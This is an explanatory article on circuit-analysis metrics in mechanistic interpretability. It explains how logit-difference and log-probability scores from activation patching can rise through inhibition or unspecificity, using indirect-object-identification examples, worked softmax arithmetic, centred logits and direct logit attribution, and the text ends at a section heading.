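# Inhibition and Unspecificity in Circuit-Analysis Metrics: When a Score Rises for the Wrong Reason

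## How a circuit experiment becomes a score

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, changes some of the model's internal activity while it processes a sentence, and measures how the answer changes. If the answer improves, the researcher credits the parts whose activity was changed. The result is usually a single number, which can rise for several reasons. The correct answer may have gained support, a wrong answer may have lost support (inhibition), or all the plausible answers may have gained support together (unspecificity). Simply damaging the model can also raise some scores.

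### Logits, probabilities and the running sum

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and rates every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. The raw rating is the token's logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and it means something only in comparison with the other logits: adding 1 to all of them leaves the predictions as they were. A function with the name softmax turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that for a token t

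P(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ exp(logit(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Taking the natural logarithm gives the log-probability,

log P(t) = logit(t) − log Σ exp(logit(v)),

which researchers measure in nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability). The last term is the same for all tokens. It drops out when one subtracts one token's log-probability from another's, and what remains is the difference of their two logits. This logit difference, correct answer minus a chosen wrong answer, is a standard score in circuit work.

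A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes its logits from a sum of its components' outputs. Each token position has a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and every component reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a head "attends" to a position to the degree that it draws on that position. The other main components, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), are small networks that work on each position separately. At the end, the model rescales the vector (a step called layer norm) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to produce the logits. Apart from the rescaling, each component's output therefore adds to or subtracts from each token's logit.

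*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a circuit as a collection of model components responsible for a particular behaviour, and adds that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest such collection.

### The task with two names

Much of the evidence on scoring comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs this task. The model has to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the indirect object, "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

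Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which for a single sentence would make Mary about 35 times as likely as John. Yet Mary's mean probability was only 49%. John's can hardly be more than a few percent, so close to half of the probability was on other tokens. A component could therefore change Mary's probability considerably by shifting probability to or from those tokens, without affecting the choice between Mary and John.

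The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Each head is identified by its layer number and then its head number, both counted from zero.

| Class | What the heads do on the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
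| Induction | Produce a similar signal by another route, with the help of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | At the last token, steer the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover (10.7, 11.10) | Lower the logit of whichever name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Move the name to the output if a researcher disables the Name Movers |

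Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident when they disabled all the Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads compensated. They also didn't expect to find heads that push against the correct answer, and could only speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions.

### Three runs and one number

Most of the scores in this field come from activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. On the IOI sentence, the runs are as follows.

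1. The clean run: the model processes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the researcher saves its internal activations.
2. The corrupted run: the model processes the same sentence with "Mary" in place of the second "John". The right answer is now "John".
3. The patched run: the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component, say a single attention head, with the output saved from the clean run.

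If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", that head's output carried some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. Zhang and Nanda repeated the patched run for every head in GPT-2 small, averaged the results over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect. In their corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03.

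To put effects on a common scale they divided by the distance between the first two runs. With LD for the logit difference between Mary and John, the normalised score is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

The score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean logit difference (LD). Suppose LD is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run. The patch has raised LD by 2.1, and the gap between the corrupted and clean runs is 7, so the score is 0.3. It would be the same whether Mary's logit had risen by 2.1 or John's had fallen by 2.1. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It was 1.04 when Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-Inhibition heads.

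The recipe has changed little since, though the names for the two prompts vary. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, uses the same ratio with a "donor" and a "base" prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for people outside the field, uses the same arithmetic with three runs and two prompts, a "source" and a "target".

Studies differ in the direction of the patch. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, as above, and shows which activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and shows which activations the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a component C fires only if both A and B do. Denoising A alone achieves nothing, since B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs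 only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising either one alone does no harm. Wang and colleagues worked mainly in the noising direction. They ran the model on IOI sentences and replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. Replacing the contributions of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, which identified them as Name Movers, while replacing those of 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, which identified them as Negative Name Movers.

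The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much. Symmetric token replacement swaps a key word for a similar one, such as John for Mary or the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The main alternative adds large random noise to the model's internal representation of the key word. Zhang and Nanda prefer replacement because it produces an ordinary sentence of the kind the model handles well. They checked this on the Name Movers, which give the indirect object 0.58 of their attention on average on clean prompts. After a replacement, the heads behaved as usual with the two names' roles exchanged. Under random noise, they gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other, which looks more like a broken mechanism than a working one with a different input.

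Even a well-formed corrupted prompt tests only what differs between it and the original. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the Name Movers when they changed the second "John", but found all three under almost every variant of the method when they changed the two names in the first clause. A head can therefore score low because the prompts never varied what it responds to.

### Where the two names come from

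The terms "unspecificity" and "inhibition" began as entries in a list of flaws, in Heimersheim and Nanda's review of the common metrics. Heimersheim and Nanda broadly approve of the log-probability of the correct answer, but they note that it saturates. Once the correct answer is the model's top guess, the log-probability barely grows however much more confident the model becomes. They also list unspecificity and inhibition, which are two ways to misread a rise in the log-probability.

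Under unspecificity they write that a researcher who uses this metric loses the ability to control for other properties. On the IOI sentence it cannot separate components that increase the probability of both John and Mary from components that increase only Mary's. Under inhibition they write that, to increase the log-probability of John, the model can either increase John's logit or decrease other top logits, and that it is hard to distinguish which is happening. (This entry takes John as the answer for its example, although in their IOI sentence the correct name is Mary.)

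Neither entry calls the effect a mistake. Someone who wants to know why the model expects a name at all has good reason to count a component that raises the logit of every name. The stated reason for separating the two routes to a higher log-probability is that "the two operations likely have different mechanisms". This is a conjecture from experience, with no experiment offered for it at that point, but a hypothetical component described elsewhere in the same text makes it easy to believe. The component subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that occurs twice. On the John and Mary sentence, it raises the logit difference by 1 without any information about Mary. A researcher who took the score as a sign that the component supports "Mary" would look inside it for a copy of that name and not find one.

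The component also shows that inhibition is not limited to the log-probability, where the list places it. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about the logit difference, which can improve because the model got better at the correct answer or worse at the incorrect one. They advise checking the individual answers.

The labels may be somewhat older than 2024. Heimersheim and Nanda mention in the forum version of *How to use and interpret activation patching* that they shared an earlier version in July 2023 with scholars of MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers. Two months later, Zhang and Nanda described unspecificity without naming it. They imagined a head that boosts the logits of all names, and argued that such a head, even if important, does not belong in the IOI circuit. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) addresses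 inhibition, also without naming it. It compares the change in the correct option's logit with the mean change over all four options, because some components may support the correct answer by decreasing the logits of incorrect ones.

"Inhibition" has a different meaning in the name of the IOI circuit's S-Inhibition heads. These heads reduce the Name Movers' *attention* to the repeated name, here John, which is the subject (the "S"). When Wang and colleagues disrupted them, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-Inhibition heads affect the logits only afterwards, when the Name Movers copy whatever they are attending to, and may well raise Mary's logit as well as lower John's.

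### The same worry in image models

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had met the same problem in image classifiers a decade earlier. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), they wanted to see what a network had learned about a class such as "goose". They started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the network's score for the class, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. Like a language model, the network produced a raw score for each of its 1,000 classes, and softmax turned these scores into probabilities. They maximised the raw score because the probability of a class can also rise through "minimising the scores of other classes", and an image that does this need not look like a goose. They also tried maximising the probability, found the results "not visually prominent", and took this as confirmation of their reasoning.

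It was fairly weak confirmation, since poor images can have more than one cause. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues also got better images from raw scores, and they agreed that the easiest way to increase a class's probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. But they also suggested another explanation, that optimising through the softmax function is simply harder. In their experience, a mathematically equivalent and usually more tractable form of the objective did no better than optimising the probabilities directly. We would expect that form to help if difficulty were the only cause, so the result somewhat favours the older explanation, though they left the matter open.

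The precedent applies only partly to circuits. An optimiser takes the easiest route to a higher score, so it can be expected to lower the alternatives when that is easier than raising the target. A patch, by contrast, copies in an activation from another prompt, and how often it works by lowering the alternatives has to be measured. The 2013 remedy is also insufficient for a language model. Mary's raw logit does not depend on John's, so using it avoids the problem of inhibition, but a component that adds the same amount to every logit in the vocabulary would raise Mary's logit without changing the model's prediction.

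## Why different changes in the output give the same score

A patch can change the logit of every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2), but a score reduces all of these changes to one number, so many different sets of changes must give the same score. The softmax formula shows which ones. If z is a logit and c is the correct answer, the log-probability of c is log p(c) = z(c) − log Σ exp z(v), where the sum is over every token v in the vocabulary, including c.

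### How much each logit counts

Raising z(c) slightly increases the first term by the same amount, but it also increases the sum, to the extent that c already contributes to it, so log p(c) rises at a rate of 1 − p(c). Slightly lowering the logit of another token v leaves the first term unchanged and shrinks the sum, so log p(c) rises at a rate of p(v). Both rates follow from a derivation in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026), which shows that a loss comparing the model's probabilities p with target probabilities q has slope p − q with respect to the logits. If the target puts all the probability on c, the loss is −log p(c), and reversing the sign of the slope gives the two rates.

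For a larger change of size d, the exact gains in log p(c) are

- d − log(1 − p(c) + p(c)·exp(d)) from raising c,
- −log(1 − p(v)·(1 − exp(−d))) from lowering v.

Lowering v can raise log p(c) by at most −log(1 − p(v)), which is the gain from removing v from the vocabulary altogether. That is 0.01 nats if v has 1% of the probability and 2.3 nats if it has 90%. So inhibition matters most when the corrupted run puts much of its probability on the wrong answer.

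The usual corrupted prompt for the IOI task is designed so that "John" is the right answer, and "Mary" gets a probability of only 3% on average. "John" should get about half, since GPT-2 small gives the correct name roughly that probability on ordinary IOI sentences. If we treat these averages as a single typical prompt, then for small changes log p(Mary) rises by 0.97 for each unit of logit added to Mary and by about 0.5 for each unit taken from John. Removing John completely would raise Mary's probability from 3% to about 6%. Another corrupted prompt replaces the original names with three unrelated ones, and Zhang and Nanda found that Mary's probability there was only 0.0005. John's is presumably negligible too, since the name no longer appears in the sentence, so lowering its logit would barely change log p(Mary), though lowering the logit of one of the new names might raise it considerably.

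The rates for the logit difference are much simpler. Raising Mary's logit by 1 or lowering John's by 1 increases the difference by 1, and changing any other token's logit has no effect on it, whatever the probabilities are.

### An example with nine tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has nine tokens. We can call exp(logit) a token's weight, so a token's probability is its weight divided by the total weight. Let Mary have weight 1, John weight 2 and the other seven tokens weight 1 each. The total is 10, so Mary has a probability of 10% and John 20%. Multiplying a weight by 4 adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the logit. Here are four things a patch might do.

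| Change to the weights | Change in log p(Mary) | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mary times 4 | +1.12 | +1.39 |
| John divided by 4 | +0.16 | +1.39 |
| Mary and John both times 4 | +0.74 | 0 |
| The seven others divided by 4 | +0.74 | 0 |

Raising Mary's logit increases the logit difference by as much as lowering John's logit by the same amount. The log-probability of Mary distinguishes these changes here only because John had little probability to lose. If John instead started with a weight of 200, a probability of 96%, raising Mary's logit would increase log p(Mary) by 1.37, and lowering John's would increase it by 1.28. A researcher who saw either number could not tell which token's logit had changed.

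The third and fourth rows have the same values in both columns, and any other score computed from the output would also be the same for both. The final weights are 4 for Mary, 8 for John and 1 for each other token in the third row, and 1, 2 and 0.25 in the fourth. Every weight in the third row is four times its counterpart in the fourth, and dividing by the total removes that factor. Both changes therefore leave Mary at 21%, John at 42% and the others at about 5% each.

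### Why the output has no zero point

Multiplying every weight by the same factor is the same as adding a constant k to every logit, and softmax is blind to it:

exp(z(t) + k) / Σ exp(z(v) + k) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v)).

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) describe this geometrically in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. If each token has its own axis, a full set of logits is a point, and softmax maps all points on the same diagonal line to the same probabilities. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves the converse, that two sets of logits with the same probabilities can differ only by a constant added to every logit. This is because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities determines the difference between their logits. The output therefore determines every difference between logits, but nothing else about them.

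A patch that raises the correct answer's logit by d produces the same output probabilities as one that lowers every other logit by d, because the two resulting sets of logits differ only by the constant d. We therefore can't tell from these probabilities whether a patch boosted the correct answer or suppressed everything else.

A researcher can look up whether Mary's raw logit went up, but that value depends on an arbitrary feature of the weights. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final state of the residual stream. Adding the same extra vector to every token's vector shifts all the logits on any given text by the same amount, so the model's predictions stay the same. However, it can change what the model's components do to the raw logits. With a suitable extra vector, a head that added 2 to Mary's logit and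 nothing to the others becomes a head that adds nothing to Mary's and subtracts 2 from all the others. It would be odd to say that the head boosts Mary in one of these models and suppresses the other tokens in the other model, when both make the same predictions.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) removes a component that all the logits share in order to store the output layer at lower precision. It also describes an exception. Some models limit extreme logits before softmax by replacing each logit z with s·tanh(z/s) for some cap s, and a constant added before this step does change the predictions. With a cap of 30, logits of 10 and 13 end up 2.6 apart, but adding 10 to both leaves them only 1.9 apart. For such a model, the argument applies to the logits after the cap, so those are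 the ones to compare.

### Raised or lowered relative to what?

Biologists who study communities of microbes have the same problem, because DNA sequencing measures each species' share of a sample but not the number of cells. In *Establishing microbial composition measurement standards with reference frames*, Morton, Marotz and colleagues (2019) imagine two species, A and B, that are equally common before a treatment. Afterwards, A is twice as common as B. A may have stayed constant while B halved, quadrupled while B doubled, or halved while B fell to a quarter.

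Morton and colleagues also tested a real case. They took saliva samples before and after people brushed their teeth, then counted the cells and sequenced the DNA. The share of *Actinomyces* bacteria rose significantly after brushing, but their cell count did not. The total number of cells had fallen, and *Haemophilus*, another genus, had fallen more. The ratio of the two genera was the same whether calculated from shares or from counts. Morton and colleagues recommend such ratios, in which the denominator serves as a "reference frame".

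Circuit analysis has a harder problem than the biologists did. They had a true count that could settle the question, but the model's output has no such count, because the common constant doesn't affect the model's predictions. We can therefore say whether a patch raised Mary only relative to some reference, and in the nine-token example the choice of reference changes the answer considerably.

| Change to the weights | Mary against John | Against the seven others | Against the vocabulary mean | Against all other tokens combined |
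|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary times 4 | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.23 | +1.39 |
| John divided by 4 | +1.39 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.18 |
| Both names times 4 | 0 | +1.39 | +1.08 | +0.88 |
| Seven others divided by 4 | 0 | +1.39 | +1.08 | +0.88 |

The logit difference uses John as the reference, so it cannot distinguish a gain for Mary from a loss for John. Using the seven other tokens as the reference does distinguish them. Mary gains 1.39 against those tokens in the first row and nothing in the second, where John loses 1.39 against them. This is why it helps to name control tokens, which are words that should not change in the task.

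Microbiologists use a similar method. *A mathematical framework to correct for compositionality in microbiome data sets* describes adding a known amount of a foreign microbe to every sample and measuring each species relative to it. But a researcher who picks control tokens has no such known quantity. They can only assume that the patch didn't change the control tokens, and "didn't change" itself needs a reference. They can check only whether the control tokens stayed fixed relative to one another and to most of the vocabulary.

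The most common general reference is the mean logit over the vocabulary. Subtracting it gives the centred logit, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probability and the geometric mean of all the probabilities. Statisticians call this the centred log-ratio. Since it depends only on probabilities, the arbitrary constant no longer affects it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that someone who can obtain only log-probabilities from a commercial model cannot recover its logits, but can still compute the centred logits, because centring the log-probabilities gives the same numbers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a study of how models compensate for disabled parts, centres its logits for the same reason.

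The mean also has a weakness, because it shifts when a single logit changes. In the first row of the table, only Mary's weight changed, yet the centred logits of the eight other tokens all fell by 0.15. The same problem is described in the microbiome literature. *Zero is not absence* gives an example with six species, three of which have exactly the same share in two populations, although their ratios to the geometric mean all differ between the two.

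The mean also weights every token equally, however improbable. Suppose 40,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 have a combined probability of 0.1%, and a component lowers their logits by 2. The centred logit of "Mary" rises by 1.6, but its log-probability rises by less than 0.001.

The last column avoids this by comparing Mary with all other tokens combined, so each token counts in proportion to its probability. This quantity is the log-odds, log p(c) − log(1 − p(c)). However, when one competitor has nearly all the probability, the log-odds in effect compares Mary with that competitor alone. If John starts at 96%, cutting John's weight to a quarter raises the log-odds almost as much as multiplying Mary's weight by 4.

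We don't think any one of these references is right for every purpose. Image researchers have given opposite advice, apparently for this reason. Simonyan and colleagues chose raw class scores so that their images could not do well by lowering the scores of other classes. *Score-CAM* (2019), a method that highlights the regions of an image that support a class, recommends the scores after softmax. On a picture with a dog and a cat, using the raw "cat" score highlighted both animals, while using the softmax score distinguished them. Presumably the dog region raised the raw scores of both classes, and the comparison built into softmax cancelled the shared increase. This is only one picture, but it fits the arithmetic, since raw scores are immune to inhibition but exposed to unspecificity.

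It is sensible to report more than one quantity. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) reported both logits and probabilities. They argue that logits can reveal components that demote a particular answer, and that probabilities help to separate changes specific to the answer letters from shifts across the whole vocabulary. They also plotted the highest value of any token outside the answer letters.

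### Splitting the log-probability

Unspecificity is a statement about a group of tokens, so it helps to give the group its own term. Let S be the set of candidate answers, P(S) their total probability, and p(c | S) the share of that total that belongs to c. The probability of c is the product of the two, and therefore

log p(c) = log P(S) + log p(c | S).

The equation log p(c) = log P(S) + log p(c | S) is exact for any set S that contains c. Call log P(S) the set term and log p(c | S) the choice term. If a patch adds the same amount to the logit of every candidate, the choice term doesn't change and the entire effect is in the set term. With two candidates, the choice term equals −log(1 + exp(−LD)), where LD is the logit difference, so it depends only on LD. With four candidates, such as the letters A to D, it depends on all three logit differences between the correct letter and the wrong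 ones.

Applied to the nine tokens, with Mary and John as the set, the split looks like this.

| Change to the weights | Set term | Choice term | log p(Mary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary times 4 | +0.43 | +0.69 | +1.12 |
| John divided by 4 | −0.53 | +0.69 | +0.16 |
| Both names times 4 | +0.74 | 0 | +0.74 |
| Seven others divided by 4 | +0.74 | 0 | +0.74 |

In the first two rows, Mary's share of the names goes from one third to two thirds, so the choice term rises by log 2 in both. The set term differs in sign because the pair of names gains probability when Mary rises and loses it when John falls. In the last two rows, the names gain probability relative to everything else, but Mary's share of the names stays the same. A positive set term does not by itself show that all the candidates rose, since the set term also went up in the first row, where only Mary moved.

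We can also use the split to calculate how much unspecificity can raise the score. A small, equal increase in all the candidates' logits raises log p(c) at a rate of 1 − P(S), and an increase of any size can add at most −log P(S). For GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, where the two names have about half of the probability, this maximum is roughly 0.7 nats. If the candidates already have 99% of the probability, the maximum is 0.01 nats, so the log-probability in practice measures only the choice between candidates.

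How much probability the candidates receive depends heavily on the prompt. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured P(S) for six models of the GPT-3 generation. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they varied whether the prompt contained the question, the list of possible answers, or both. Adding the list raised P(S) from 0% to 67% on average and changed accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding the question raised P(S) by 3 points and accuracy by 12. If accuracy is a rough proxy for the choice term, the list mostly affected the set term and the question mostly affected the choice term.

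For two of the models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, prompts that put more total probability on the listed answers, P(S), even tended to give lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.84 on MMLU. When the prompt contained one solved example and labelled the answers with letters, P(S) came close to 100% for all six models. These models are old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But P(S) takes little compute to measure, and in a circuit study on a new model it shows how much of a rise in log p(c) could be unspecific.

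These results depend on which tokens go into S, and more than one choice may be reasonable. Suppose that two of the seven other tokens are also names, Alice and Bob, which do not occur in the sentence. We can then split the tokens into names and other words, and split the names into those that occur in the sentence and those that don't. If a component raises both Mary and John by a factor of 4, a little over half of Mary's gain (0.39 of 0.74) comes from names gaining on other words, and the rest comes from Mary and John gaining on Alice and Bob. A component that raised all four names equally would produce only the first kind of gain. If S contained only Mary and John, the effects of both components would fall entirely in the set term, although the first component must be using the names in the sentence and the second may only be predicting that some name comes next.

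## Measuring each answer separately

A rise in the logit difference does not show which answer's logit changed, so each needs to be measured separately. This takes almost no extra computation, because the patched run already produces a logit for every token. A researcher can record both answers' logits after each patch, or use direct logit attribution, which calculates how much one component's output adds to each answer's logit.

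### Recording both answers after a patch

For each pair of prompts, the procedure is as follows.

1. In the clean, corrupted and patched runs, save the logits of Mary, John and a few control tokens, and the mean logit over the vocabulary.
2. Subtract each run's mean from its logits to get the centred logits.
3. For each token, subtract the corrupted run's centred logit from the patched run's.

Suppose Mary's centred logit rises by 0.3 and John's falls by 1.7. The logit difference rises by 2, mostly because John's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping such results in one large table, with a row for each patch and a column for each metric.

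Comparing changes in the two answers' log-probabilities can be badly misleading, even though log-probabilities don't depend on the arbitrary constant that softmax ignores. Suppose the correct answer has weight 9, the wrong answer has weight 1, and the thousands of other tokens together have almost none. A patch multiplies the correct answer's weight by 4 and changes nothing else. The correct answer's log-probability rises by only 0.08, because its probability was already 90%. The wrong answer's probability drops from 1/10 to 1/37, so its log-probability falls by 1.31. The logit difference rises by 1.39, and 94% of that rise appears to come from suppression of the wrong answer, even though the patch didn't change that answer's logit.

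| Starting weights (correct, wrong) | Change | log p(correct) | log p(wrong) | Centred logit, correct | Centred logit, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | Correct times 4 | +0.08 | −1.31 | +1.39 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | Wrong divided by 4 | +0.08 | −1.31 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 1, 36 | Correct times 4 | +1.31 | −0.08 | +1.39 | 0 |
| 1, 36 | Wrong divided by 4 | +1.31 | −0.08 | 0 | −1.39 |

When two answers have nearly all the probability, each one's log-probability depends only on the logit difference, so recording both doesn't show which logit moved. Whether a gain looks like promotion or suppression then depends on where the model started. Every gain looks like suppression if the model already favoured the correct answer, and like promotion if it strongly favoured the wrong one, as it usually does in corrupted runs.

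The centred logits distinguish the cases because they compare each answer's logit with the mean over the whole vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a change of 1.39 in one logit moves that mean by less than 0.0001. Log-probabilities also become more informative when other tokens have most of the probability, because a change in one answer's logit then hardly affects the softmax denominator.

### What centring can hide

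The vocabulary mean counts rare and common tokens equally, but some components affect the two very differently. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. One such neuron, in the model Pythia 410M, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones.

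Suppose a neuron of this kind lowers a token's logit by 0.2 for every nat by which its log-frequency exceeds the vocabulary average. If "Mary" is 5 nats above average and "John" 6, Mary's centred logit falls by 1.0 and John's by 1.2. The centred logit of every other word as common as "Mary" also falls by 1.0, so the neuron isn't targeting the two names, though it would seem to be if only they were measured. A control token of similar frequency would reveal this. The neuron also raises the logit difference by 0.2, even though it has no information about who gave the milk to whom.

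The gap between the two names in this example is realistic. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda puts "John" at two to three times the frequency of "Mary", a gap of 0.7 to 1.1 nats. He also found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favours John's logit by about 1, on a task where the total logit difference is only about 3. To correct for this, he runs every sentence a second time with the names swapped and averages the results, which cancels any constant preference for one name.

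The choice of control token also matters. Nanda considers a patch from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, and supposes that Rome has a logit of 100 in the corrupted run, every other token has a logit of 0, and the patch merely removes Rome's advantage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the log-probability of "Paris" would rise from −100 to about −11, although the patch carried no information about Paris. The logit difference between Paris and Berlin would stay at 0, and he suggests that it may be the most principled score here. Berlin is a good control for testing whether the model now ranks Paris above other cities, but it can't show whether the patch boosted cities in general, so it is worth also recording an ordinary word that doesn't name a city.

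### Three scores for each patch

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) reported scores for both answers throughout a patching experiment. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 36 layers. Each prompt states a goal, such as cooking a family dinner or becoming a top chef, and asks whether it is short-term or long-term. The model should continue with "short" or "long". They wrote 200 pairs of prompts, kept the 160 that the model answered correctly, and patched each pair in both directions, so that "short" was the right answer in half of the experiment and "long" in the other half.

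For each patch, they reported normalised scores for the logit difference, the log-probability of the clean (right) answer and the log-probability of the corrupted (wrong) answer. They reversed the sign of the last score, so −1 means that the patch lowered the wrong answer's log-probability as much as the clean run does, and a positive value means that the patch raised it.

Because each score has its own denominator, the effects don't add up. When "short" was right, patching the MLP in layer 27 gave +0.131 for the logit difference and −0.121 for the wrong answer. The effect on the right answer was 1.21 times as large as the effect on the wrong one, or about +0.146. The logit difference lies between 0.121 and 0.146 because, for any single pair of prompts, it is an average of the two effects, weighted by each answer's range in nats:

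LD effect = (R(right) × effect on right − R(wrong) × effect on wrong) / (R(right) + R(wrong)),

where R is the distance between an answer's log-probabilities in the clean and corrupted runs. The denominators also affect comparisons between the answers. If the right answer's range is 5 nats and the wrong answer's is 20, effects of +0.4 and −0.1 are both changes of 2 nats.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the last token. Patching before layer 20 had almost no effect on the logit difference, but by layer 27 the patch restored about 80% of it. In the last layers, the patch also lowered the wrong answer almost as far as the clean run did. They then patched the attention output of one layer at a time. Layer 24 had the largest effect, restoring 0.308 of the logit difference when "short" was right. In seven of eight cases (the four main attention layers in two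 directions), the effect on the right answer was at least four times the effect on the wrong one.

Attention therefore seemed to promote the right answer without doing much to the wrong one, so they guessed that the MLPs suppressed the wrong answer. Their MLP patches did not support this guess, because the main MLP layers also affected the right answer more than the wrong one. The strongest suppression they found in the late MLPs was the −0.121 at layer 27, and in the other direction the same layer made the wrong answer slightly more likely (+0.078). They concluded that the suppression builds up from many small contributions by attention and MLPs.

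The table of weights suggests another possible explanation. In the unpatched runs, the logit of the answer that fitted the prompt was on average about 12 higher than the other answer's. A patch that restored 30% of the logit difference would take it from −12 to −4.8. If "short" and "long" had all the probability, the right answer's log-probability would then rise by 7.2 nats and the wrong answer's would fall by 0.008, whichever logit had moved. The wrong answer's log-probability would fall substantially only if a patch brought the logit difference close to zero or made it positive. Patching the late residual stream does that, but patching one attention layer doesn't. We would therefore see strong suppression in the residual stream and hardly any in a single component, whether every component was a suppressor or none was.

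One result shows that the real model was not quite in this position. When "long" was right, patching the MLP in the last layer had an effect of +0.167 on "short", the wrong answer. A log-probability can't exceed 0, so "short" must have started below that limit. If we can treat the averages as values for one typical prompt, we calculate that "short" had at most about 18% of the probability in the corrupted run, and that most of the rest was on tokens other than the two answers. Removing "short" would then have added only 0.2 nats to the log-probability of "long", whereas the main attention layers probably added several. So the promotion of "long" looks genuine when it is the right answer. The calculation doesn't cover prompts where "short" is right.

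Centred logits would test the claim more directly. In a separate, gradient-based part of the study, Rios-Sialer and colleagues scored each option's raw logit to tell promotion from inhibition. Raw logits avoid the saturation problem but still need centring or a control token.

### Direct logit attribution

A patch affects everything downstream of it, so researchers use direct logit attribution to measure what a component directly contributes to each answer's logit. The method relies on the fact that the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs. The steps for one prompt are as follows.

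1. Run the model and save each component's output at the last token. Also save the factor σ by which the final layer norm divides the residual stream.
2. Take the unembedding vectors for Mary and John, including layer norm's learned weights, and subtract from each the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary.
3. For a component with output c, subtract the mean of c's entries, divide by σ, and take the dot product with each answer's vector.

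With u(t) for the adjusted vector of token t, the component's contribution to the centred logit of t is

(c − mean(c)) · u(t) / σ.

A researcher can check the calculation by confirming that the contributions of all components, plus the input embeddings and fixed biases, add up to the model's actual centred logits. Suppose one head contributes +1.5 to Mary and +0.1 to John, and another contributes 0 to Mary and −1.4 to John. Each adds 1.4 to the logit difference, but only the first raises Mary's centred logit. Researchers often project a component directly onto the difference between the two answers' vectors, which gives 1.4 for both heads and hides this distinction.

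The method needs no corrupted prompt, and its results don't saturate, but it counts only what a component writes directly to the output. An S-Inhibition head in the IOI circuit may score close to zero because it works by changing what the Name Movers attend to. The method also treats σ as fixed, although σ depends on all the components together.

### How the final normalisation interferes

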